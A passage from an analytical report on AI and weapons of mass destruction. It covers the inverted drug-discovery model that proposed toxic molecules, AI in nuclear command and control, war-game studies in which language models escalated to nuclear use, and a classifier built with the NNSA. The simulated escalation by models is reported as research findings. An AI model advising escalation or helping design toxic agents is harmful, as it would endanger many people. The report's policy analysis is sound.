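Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) revisited the experiment in a follow-up paper in *AI in drug discovery*. According to Ekins's slides, this paper found that the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its lists of controlled chemicals, already covered all the compounds the software had designed. The treaty also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules. So existing law covered the molecules even though they were new to the databases. On the whole, this helps the critics,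 because it removes one of the more alarming readings of the study, in which AI produces weapons that existing rules don't cover. In a separate paper, the same four authors made ten recommendations, including keeping a human in the loop, limiting who can use a model, and requiring scientists to discuss possible misuse when they publish.

The critics seem to have had the stronger argument about new molecules. But if known agents are lethal enough, as they argued, it matters more whether AI helps people with known agents, and doubts about the 40,000 molecules don't answer that. This is the central concern of Jogalekar (2025) in *The Sarin shortcut*. He argues that generative AI and ordinary computational tools make a nerve-agent attack "marginally but consequentially more probable". He cites the 2022 study in support, but it is poor evidence for that claim because it did not involve a chatbot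 or a novice and stopped before the practical difficulties began. A test of the claim would have looked much more like the trials that developers were starting to run in biology.

### Officials, journalists and drug firms

The commentary drew far more attention than its authors expected. Ekins's slides list coverage by outlets including The Verge and the Financial Times, and he later appeared in a Netflix documentary about military AI. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, logged the study under the title *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (OECD, 2022). Nobody had made any of them, which the title indicates only with the word "Potential".

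Governments were interested too. Besides the White House science office, Ekins met the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department, he told WRAL TechWire. In June 2022 he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and the OPCW invited him to a workshop in The Hague. He later spoke to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a G7 group. Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London, told Scientific American that the research could be a "useful springboard" for policy.

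In July 2024, Ekins gave his seminar to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency had lost its legal authority to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants a year earlier, when Congress let the programme lapse. Ekins went through the 2022 experiment, then spent much of the rest of the talk on language models and protein design. He thought general chatbots were still weak at this kind of chemistry and could not predict what a molecule would do. Much stronger models have appeared since.

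One slide describes a second invitation, from 2022. An organisation that Ekins doesn't name asked him to test a model in a particular area and work out what risks it posed there and how to measure them. He altered the details for confidentiality, so the area may not have been chemical weapons. The request still shows that at least one developer or evaluator was looking for outside specialists to measure what its model could do.

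There is little evidence that drug firms changed their practices. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, promised to restrict any models it opened to outsiders. Urbina, one of its scientists, said he would discuss misuse in all his future papers. He had been surprised to find no guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry. Two years later Ekins was still presenting controls as recommendations, under which he had written "Self regulation, anyone?" His slides named no drug company that had adopted them. Shahar Avin, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the result surprised him less than the drug-discovery community's shock at it. He thought a reversed search should have been a natural test for any such company to run on its own software.

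### How a chemical example became a biological one

Writers almost immediately began describing the study as biological, and the researchers' own wording had helped them do so. The researchers called their experiment a proof of concept for "biochemical weapons", and King's College London used the phrase in the headline of its press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew gave its article an accurate headline, *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), but wrote in the text that the algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". Scientific American illustrated its article with a biohazard symbol and asked whether such software could lead to "an actual biological weapon". A careful reader need not have been misled, but these descriptions made the study easy to classify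 as biology.

In academic work on AI and weapons, the shift from chemical to biological risk was more deliberate. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an influential early account of how AI might help an attacker, opens with the drug-discovery experiment, which it accurately describes in one sentence as a way to generate blueprints for plausible toxic chemicals. The experiment serves as proof that misuse of scientific AI is a real possibility. Sandbrink then argues that biological agents may be the greater risk because some can spread from person to person, and the rest of the article is about biology.

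CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from a French research centre, makes a stronger claim. Under the heading "Bio Risk", it presents the study as a demonstration of "misuse in biological design" and says that some of the molecules "were more deadly than known chemical weapons", although the study reported only that a model predicted this. The chapter then estimates how many people have the skills to assemble a virus, which has no bearing on toxic chemicals. A student who learned about the study here would think that AI had already designed biological weapons and that someone had confirmed how deadly they were.

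The chemists themselves made a defensible version of the textbook's claim. In *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?* (Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023), three of the four original authors and a new colleague described a "déjà vu moment" over AI that designs proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. They argued that someone might redirect software that designs useful proteins towards harmful ones, such as toxins, and they found no sign in the papers on two leading protein models that the developers had considered this. But their argument is an analogy. They acknowledged that proteins are more complicated than most drugs, and the 2021 experiment did not test how well a redirected protein model would perform. It can fairly be cited as showing how easily someone could reverse a chemical design tool's aim, and as a reason for biologists to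 ask whether the same holds for their tools.

### An example without a programme

The critics offer one explanation of why nobody, at least in public, built a chemical research programme on the study. If new agents add little to the danger, a programme to watch for them would do little good. This fits Sandbrink's argument that chatbots mainly widen access to what experts can already do, while specialised design tools increase the worst harm that experts could cause. The 2022 software was a design tool. Lowe and von Csefalvay think existing chemical agents were already harmful enough for any attacker, whereas Sandbrink thinks design tools might eventually enable pathogens worse than anything in nature. The demonstration therefore seemed to matter more once writers applied it to biology, even though it had been done in chemistry.

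The 2022 demonstration also came too early to fit the way AI companies later framed the problem. When they began writing safety frameworks in 2023, their products were chatbots, and they worried about novices asking a chatbot for help. The demonstration involved an experienced toxicology modeller using his own specialised software, so a company that wanted to test a chatbot could cite the study as a reason for concern but couldn't copy its method.

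The chemists also had no obvious next experiment. A biology team could run an uplift trial and repeat it on each new model, whereas the chemists had a list of molecules that nobody should make. They could have tested whether AI helps novices with known chemical agents. Gupta and colleagues have since done so, so it can't have been impossible. But nearly all of the chemists' proposals concerned how scientists and companies ought to behave, through training, ethical guidelines, restricted access and disclosure. Few of these proposals would have shown how much AI was helping would-be attackers.

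Many people also regarded chemical weapons as a largely solved problem. The Future of Life Institute paper by Chaudhry and Klein, which called for explicit chemical testing, described the chemical attacks of the past fifty years as isolated cases and reported that the vast majority of chemical weapons had been eradicated. This was a fair summary of the stockpiles, but Syria's attacks on its own population make "isolated" seem an understatement. A funder who read the paper in early 2024 might well have directed the next grant to pandemic risk.

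Lentzos's research on biological threats may also have mattered. She and Invernizzi, a Swiss arms control expert, joined the project after the conference talk. The group looked back at earlier research that had raised fears of misuse, and the cases Ekins lists all involved viruses: mousepox, polio, horsepox and two kinds of influenza. The group thought its own case was different because those scientists had physically made something. For people who already thought in these terms, the lesson of the nerve-agent study fit naturally into the history of dangerous biology, and the protein article a year later was an obvious next step.

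Some chemical work may have followed out of public view. In August 2022 Ekins spoke to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, and to the Pentagon agency that had funded his nerve-agent project. Neither would be expected to publish much on the subject.

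## Two nuclear debates

Nuclear weapons work is more secret than chemical weapons work, but the use of AI in nuclear command and control has a large public literature and its own United Nations resolution. Command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns of attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. Specialists in this area are concerned with whether AI in these systems could make nuclear war more likely. When AI companies list nuclear weapons in a safety framework, they are usually asking instead whether a general-purpose model could help someone acquire one.

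These risks call for different remedies. A war that began with a faulty warning would involve states that already have nuclear weapons, so preventing it falls mainly to armed forces and diplomats. Acquisition concerns people or states without these weapons, and an AI developer can test its model for that danger and block some requests. Most of the attention to AI and nuclear risk appears outside AI companies' documents.

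### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. In that time officers must detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real and brief a leader, who may have only minutes to choose a response. Software that reads sensor data faster should leave more time for thought. But rivals can speed up too, and a state that fears losing its weapons in a fast attack has a reason to plan a faster response, which may use up the time saved.

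Warning systems also make mistakes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the false alarm. AI systems that learn from examples have a further weakness because there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks to learn from. Designers would have to train them largely on simulations, and a real crisis might look different. An enemy could also corrupt the training data. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, fear such "poisoning" could lead to hasty or misguided launch decisions.

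People also tend to accept a machine's output, especially when it has usually been right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Petrov could see that the reported attack was oddly small. A modern system might merge satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into a single assessment, which would give an officer fewer signs that something was wrong. A human with formal control of the decision could then still approve a machine's error, and would be more likely to do so when time was short.

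Diplomats have largely accepted this reasoning. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems, cites shortened response windows, distorted decision-making, automation bias and hallucinations (false statements that AI systems present as fact).

AI could also make some nuclear operations safer. Better analysis of the 1983 data might have caught the error before it reached Petrov. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a strategic-studies article, points to efficiency gains in predictive maintenance and operational planning, and proposes five principles for using AI in this field, including meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. The risk depends a lot on where in the system the AI is used. A program that summarises an incoming attack could badly damage a leader's judgement, while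 one that predicts when a missile part will wear out can do little harm to it.

### The specialists who took it up

Arms-control and defence researchers studied these problems years before ChatGPT. In a 2018 study published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists to argue that AI could unsettle the nuclear balance without controlling any weapon. If a state believed that better tracking would let an enemy find its mobile missiles, it might feel pressure to use them early. In 2019 Michael Horowitz and colleagues argued that states worried about their ability to retaliate would be the most tempted by risky forms of automation.

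According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), James Johnson argued in a 2023 book that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. Payne also describes survey experiments, published by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025, in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to be more credible because automation reduced human control. If threats are more believable when nobody can call them off, a government may have a reason to automate even if it understands the danger, which would make arms control harder.

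Senior military figures have also taken an interest in the subject. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set out the difficulties in the Arms Control Association's magazine. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, described a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Policymakers are also paying more attention to military AI in general. According to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, their discussions used to focus mainly on autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have discussed military AI more broadly at the UN and at a series of international summits.

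### The promise of human control

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was China's first such statement, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither government feared the other was about to give a machine control of its weapons. He called human control "a good place to start", as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports.

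The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could honour it and still let AI filter the warnings and draft the options, which is where most of the danger described above arises. Biden's own policy went further. His administration's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 restated that a human should remain "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). France and the United Kingdom also promise human involvement in actions critical to "informing" such decisions. None of these promises explains how much a human must know about a machine's assessment to count as informed.

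The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which does not bind governments, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would never start a decision to use the weapons on its own. The United States and Russia had already voted against the resolution in committee in November.

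None of the nuclear weapons states supported the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Yet *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of these decisions. So most of these governments agree on the principle but resist other states demanding it of them. The American delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations, risked a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

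The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for 2026. In the disarmament debate that October, India's representative said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

Until recently, most of this research was about systems that detect and classify. Chatbots raised the possibility that officials would ask a general-purpose model for advice in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models played invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between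 the United States and China.

Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested newer models over longer games. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the player whose action it had changed.

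| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column counts accidental as well as deliberate all-out wars. Both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule, which raised an already extreme choice to the maximum, while Gemini chose its only one deliberately. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one against itself, so 7 per cent is one case in 14.

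GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When a player took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down a quarter of the time.

This is poor evidence about what a model would advise a real president. Conceding ground was a way to lose the game, so some of the aggression may reflect the rules. Payne also couldn't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios that had them. But the results show that a model can look restrained in one setting and behave very differently in another, which makes a short safety test less reassuring.

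Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI data company Scale AI, used a simpler design on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the answer choices, and collected 380,560 responses.

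In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and also most often chose not to escalate. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The language of the prompt can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether cultural associations in Japanese would strengthen restraint, and some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese. An official who asked once, in English, would see one confident answer without knowing that asking again might reverse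 it.

Jensen and colleagues worry that models may shape the assessments and options that reach the people who make nuclear decisions, a possibility the Lima statement leaves open. They don't claim that any model is fit to make those decisions itself. AI developers supplied the models in these studies, but most of the questions and methods came from researchers in strategy and international relations. The developers' safety thresholds cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and a model could stay below all of them while giving reckless advice in a crisis.

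### Where the debates met

One AI company was nonetheless drawn into the argument over control. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question: if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse because of its ban on use with autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had made an offer covering missile defence. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports both accounts. The two sides still disagreed about what had been said in late February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated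 the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to employ nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement.

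The order also affected Anthropic's work on nuclear acquisition. Its partner in that work is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The dispute over who controls weapons had therefore put at risk the best-known public effort to test whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

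### What the government shares with Anthropic

Anthropic dates its partnership with the NNSA to April 2024, but its May 2025 system card dates it to February 2024. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. The agency and the company then moved from testing the models to monitoring how people used them.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Salem (2025) reported the announcement in August 2025 in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*.

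The NNSA withheld its classified knowledge, and Anthropic withheld its users' conversations. To check the classifier without exchanging either, Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial test cases. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

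This was a sensible workaround, and it shows that a government can help a company guard against a danger without fully explaining it. But the public still can't see the indicators or what the testers found in their year with the models.

### What the 96 per cent figure means

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, a figure Anthropic usually rounds to 96.

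The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole set and 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts. About 73 per cent of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, leaving around 80 harmless ones in a set of just over 300. Getting all 80 right is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would also get all 80 right about 45 per cent of the time.

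Even a small rate of false alarms matters because dangerous conversations are rare in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Reviewers would then receive about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so accuracy on a test of mostly harmful prompts can't predict how useful the alarms will be.

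Anthropic had a similar problem when it began monitoring a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is useful evidence, though testers who write deliberately alarming questions are easier to catch than someone who hides their purpose.

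The 96 per cent figure measures how well a filter recognises a topic, not how much knowledge of nuclear weapons Claude has or how much it would help someone who wanted one. A perfect filter would score 100 per cent whether the model was harmless or very dangerous. Measuring how much the model would help would take an uplift trial, as in biology.

### Why so little is public

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI explains why it doesn't run a similar public programme of tests for nuclear risk. It says nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It gives two reasons. A bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get, and much of the necessary knowledge is secret and controlled by law.

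The physical obstacles are a reason to think the danger is small, while secrecy is only a reason to think that outsiders can't measure it. A reader of OpenAI's paragraph could easily confuse the two reasons, but a company could be unable to test for a risk whether the risk is serious or trivial.

The legal difficulty comes from the US Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. Officials have long held that this applies even to information people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had researched without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how broadly the rule applies.

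This makes even a modest test awkward for an AI company. Biologists can write hard questions from published papers, mark the answers and publish the scores. A test of nuclear knowledge that went beyond textbook physics would need an answer key that only people with security clearance could check, and the key might be secret. The result might be too, because officials who announced that a model had answered a particular question correctly would be confirming the answer.

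Public records can therefore make a risk look neglected when people are working on it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card has no nuclear results, although the NNSA had been testing the company's models for more than a year by then. Nuclear acquisition must get more attention than publications show, because the people best placed to study it have the least freedom to publish.

Outsiders can't tell how much classified work governments do on AI-enabled nuclear risk. Secrecy would hide a large programme and a small one equally well, so it isn't evidence that governments are adequately addressing the risk. Secrecy also doesn't prevent all public research on nuclear weapons. Command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, but scholars have written about them for decades because they can study false alarms, crises and human judgement without knowing how a warhead works. Research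 on how someone might acquire a nuclear weapon runs into classified information much sooner.

The NNSA or its partners could publish how many models the agency has examined, when it did so and whether any result led a company to strengthen its safeguards, without revealing anything useful to a weapon maker. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier after a year of government testing suggests that someone thought the risk worth watching. It may also have been simple caution, and the reason isn't clear from the published account.

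## The case that biology is simply more dangerous

The companies that put biology first say they do so because a biological attack could kill far more people than a chemical one. In the 2025 footnote that gives biological tests priority, OpenAI cites "the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones" without elaborating. Elsewhere in the same document, it says that a new threat as severe as the most dangerous known pathogens could cause "millions of deaths" and that society would have few safeguards against it. For known agents, including chemical ones, it expects more frequent terrorism but gives no death toll.

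Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a virus could spread "far beyond the initial target", which Anthropic regards as a difference in kind from weapons with local effects. The paper adds that advances in biotechnology have lowered some of the material barriers, but it puts severity first. It places AI-enabled biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

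In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic applied the argument to chemistry. It reasoned that a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving the authorities chances to notice along the way. Someone who released a contagious disease might need to succeed only once. This is the best part of the severity argument because it explains why a chemical weapon that is terrible in one place may still not cause a catastrophe.

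Anthropic's evidence for the biological side is weaker. It cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, that the 1918 influenza killed 2 per cent of the world's population and that the Black Death killed 30 per cent of Europe's. No one has shown that any of these outbreaks began as an attack. They are good evidence of how bad an outbreak can get, but not of how likely a person is to cause one.

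### What one attack could do

Official comparisons of chemical, biological, and nuclear weapons are much older than the worry about AI. The best known is in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for Congress when the main fear was that hostile states would acquire such weapons. Each of its figures is an estimate of the deaths from a single missile or aircraft attacking a city. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reproduces several of them.

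| Weapon | Delivered by | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | One missile | 60 to 200 |
| Nerve agent | One aircraft | 300 to 8,000 |
| Anthrax | One aircraft | 130,000 to 3 million |
| Atomic bomb, about the size of Hiroshima's | One missile | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb, one megaton | One missile | 570,000 to 1.9 million |

The agency assumed that between 3,000 and 10,000 people lived on each square kilometre and that none of them had any protection. Because of that range in density, the high death estimate for each missile is about three times the low one. Weather matters more in the aircraft cases, where it changes the death toll roughly tenfold for nerve agent and sevenfold for anthrax. For the nuclear weapons, the agency counted the area where the blast would flatten ordinary houses and assumed an explosion high enough to produce little deadly fallout. It also assumed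 that the chemical and biological weapons worked efficiently. It called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and offered the results only as a basis for comparing the weapons.

They are probably good enough for that purpose. In the same weather, the aircraft carrying anthrax killed about 330 to 1,750 times as many people as the one carrying nerve agent. The deadliest chemical case killed 8,000 people, about a sixteenth as many as the mildest anthrax case. Even if the anthrax estimates were ten times too high, anthrax would still be deadlier.

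Anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so contagion doesn't explain the gap between it and chemical weapons in the 1993 estimates. The gap exists because very little anthrax is enough to kill someone. Anthropic's argument is about contagion, which the 1993 method couldn't test because the agency counted only the people inside the area a weapon covered. The official figures therefore support ranking biology above chemistry on lethal dose, but the companies give more weight to contagion. Anthropic says that for now it prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential, which excludes anthrax, even though anthrax has the most dramatic official estimate.

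The figures are also for an attacker with a working missile or aircraft, whereas the companies' thresholds concern a novice with a chatbot. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Combating Terrorism* that less sophisticated terrorists could make and release a chemical or biological agent but would be less likely to cause mass casualties. The 1993 ranges are therefore closer to an upper limit for an attack without contagion than to a forecast. The Office of Technology Assessment described biological weapons as deadlier than nuclear ones, weight for weight, only "in principle" and under the right conditions. It thought that warning and civil defence would help much more against chemical and biological weapons than against nuclear ones.

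### What attackers have done

The record of attacks suggests the opposite. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) searched a large public terrorism database for every such incident from 1970 to 2018.

| Type of attack | Incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 347 | 921 | 13,361 |
| Biological | 31 | 9 | 806 |
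| Radiological | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chemical attacks were about eleven times as common as biological ones and killed about a hundred times as many people. Each chemical attack killed between two and three people on average, while biological attacks killed fewer than one person for every three attacks. Attacks with any of these weapons were rare, together making up less than 0.3 per cent of terrorist attacks in the period. Many were also far from what a company would call catastrophic. The chemical incidents include poisoned water sources and acid attacks, and the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway caused about two-fifths of all the chemical injuries.

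The database leaves out attacks by states, which have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. The Office of Technology Assessment lists Egypt's reported use of them in Yemen in the 1960s and Iraq's use in the 1980s. But the military analyst Anthony Cordesman, whom the agency quotes, estimated that chemical weapons caused less than 5 per cent of the more than one million casualties in the Iran-Iraq war, though he thought their effect on Iranian morale was critical. Japan attacked China with biological weapons, but historians still dispute how many people those attacks killed.

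Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo attack, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison because it tried both kinds of weapon. According to Security Today's *Anthrax/Bio-Chem Attacks Rare, Records Show* (2008), it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo and around the Japanese parliament in 1993, and both attempts failed. It later killed people with a nerve agent. If the 1993 estimates showed what such a group could achieve, the anthrax should have been hundreds of times deadlier. One sect's experience can't settle much, but it fits the database, in which terrorists have so far killed nowhere near as many people with biological weapons as those weapons could kill, even though their potential death toll is higher than that of chemical weapons.

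As one of its criteria for prioritizing threats, Anthropic's Risk Report gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging, unless Anthropic has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological terrorism, which killed nine people in 49 years, fits that description more clearly than chemical terrorism does. Anthropic's priority for biology must therefore depend on the exception. Anthropic does say that AI could remove bottlenecks in knowledge and skill, but that claim about AI's effects is different from saying that biological weapons are more severe.

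A defender of the severity argument can reply that the record doesn't include a fast-moving pandemic, the event that worries the companies. In the 31 biological incidents, attackers used or may have used anthrax 20 times, salmonella five times and the toxin ricin three times, and the other three involved faecal matter, botulinum toxin and HIV. None of these could have set off such a pandemic, so counting the incidents is a poor way to estimate the danger of one. This reply is fair, but it means the case for biology has to rest, rather than on experience, on a judgement about probabilities that nobody has observed.

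### Rare disasters and frequent attacks

In its Risk Report, Anthropic bases such judgements in principle on expected damages, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. It sometimes estimates this sum roughly and at other times reasons informally about which threats would score highest.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 200 people. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million people, roughly as many as COVID-19 did, and two analysts disagree about how likely it is.

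| Invented event | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Deliberate pandemic, first analyst | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Deliberate pandemic, second analyst | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |

If the first analyst is right, the pandemic does 50 times as much harm as the chemical attacks on average, although a person could live a long life without seeing a pandemic. If the second is right, the chemical attacks do twice as much harm as the pandemic. The average harm is equal when the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 500,000 a year.

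The absence of a deliberate pandemic from 1970 to 2018 doesn't show which analyst is right. Even if the first were correct, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through those 49 years without one, so both would have predicted none. The record rules out only very high probabilities. If the chance had been 6 per cent a year, which is 30,000 times the figure at which the ranking changes, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no such event.

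The same calculation applies to the harm that AI adds, which is the part a developer can do something about. If AI doubled the chance of the invented chemical attack, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, it would add an average of 20 deaths a year. On the first analyst's figures, AI would add as many by making a pandemic only 2 per cent more likely, a change too small for any trial to detect. So someone who accepts those figures will want to test biology even if AI helps chemists more. The argument is also hard to check, because almost any amount of biological uplift would justify it.

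### Where the cut-off falls

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets priorities differently. To be tracked, a risk must be able to cause severe harm, and OpenAI defines severe harm to people as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Frequency is not part of this test. On the second analyst's figures, chemical attacks kill twice as many people in total as pandemics, but each attack kills 200, so a company that applied the rule strictly would track pandemics and ignore chemical attacks.

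By the 1993 estimates, a nerve-agent attack by missile would kill 60 to 200 people, enough to pass the 50-death test in OpenAI's legal compliance document but well short of the thousands in the company's own test. An attack by aircraft would always pass the legal test, but would pass the company's own test only in the deadliest weather. Anthrax and nuclear weapons would pass both tests in every case. The choice between 50 deaths and thousands therefore has almost no effect on biological or nuclear weapons, but it largely decides whether chemical weapons are on the agenda.

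Counting grave injuries as well as deaths makes it somewhat easier for a chemical attack to reach OpenAI's threshold. Chemical attacks injure many more people than they kill, and the incidents that Tin and colleagues counted caused about 14 injuries for every death. A missile attack that killed 200 people and gravely injured 2,000 would reach the threshold. But most of the people injured in past attacks were not gravely hurt. The Tokyo attack, the most famous act of chemical terrorism, killed fewer than 20 people and injured about 5,500, most of them mildly, so it would probably have missed both of OpenAI's cut-offs.

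OpenAI defends the high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many harms below the bar. A company with limited staff needs a cut-off, and thousands of deaths isn't an unreasonable one. However, setting it there largely decides the question of chemical risk before anyone has estimated how often attacks would happen. Chemical weapons still qualify in both documents, so the cut-off doesn't explain why OpenAI tests them less. In the legal document, OpenAI applies the lower bar and still gives biological tests priority, again because of severity.

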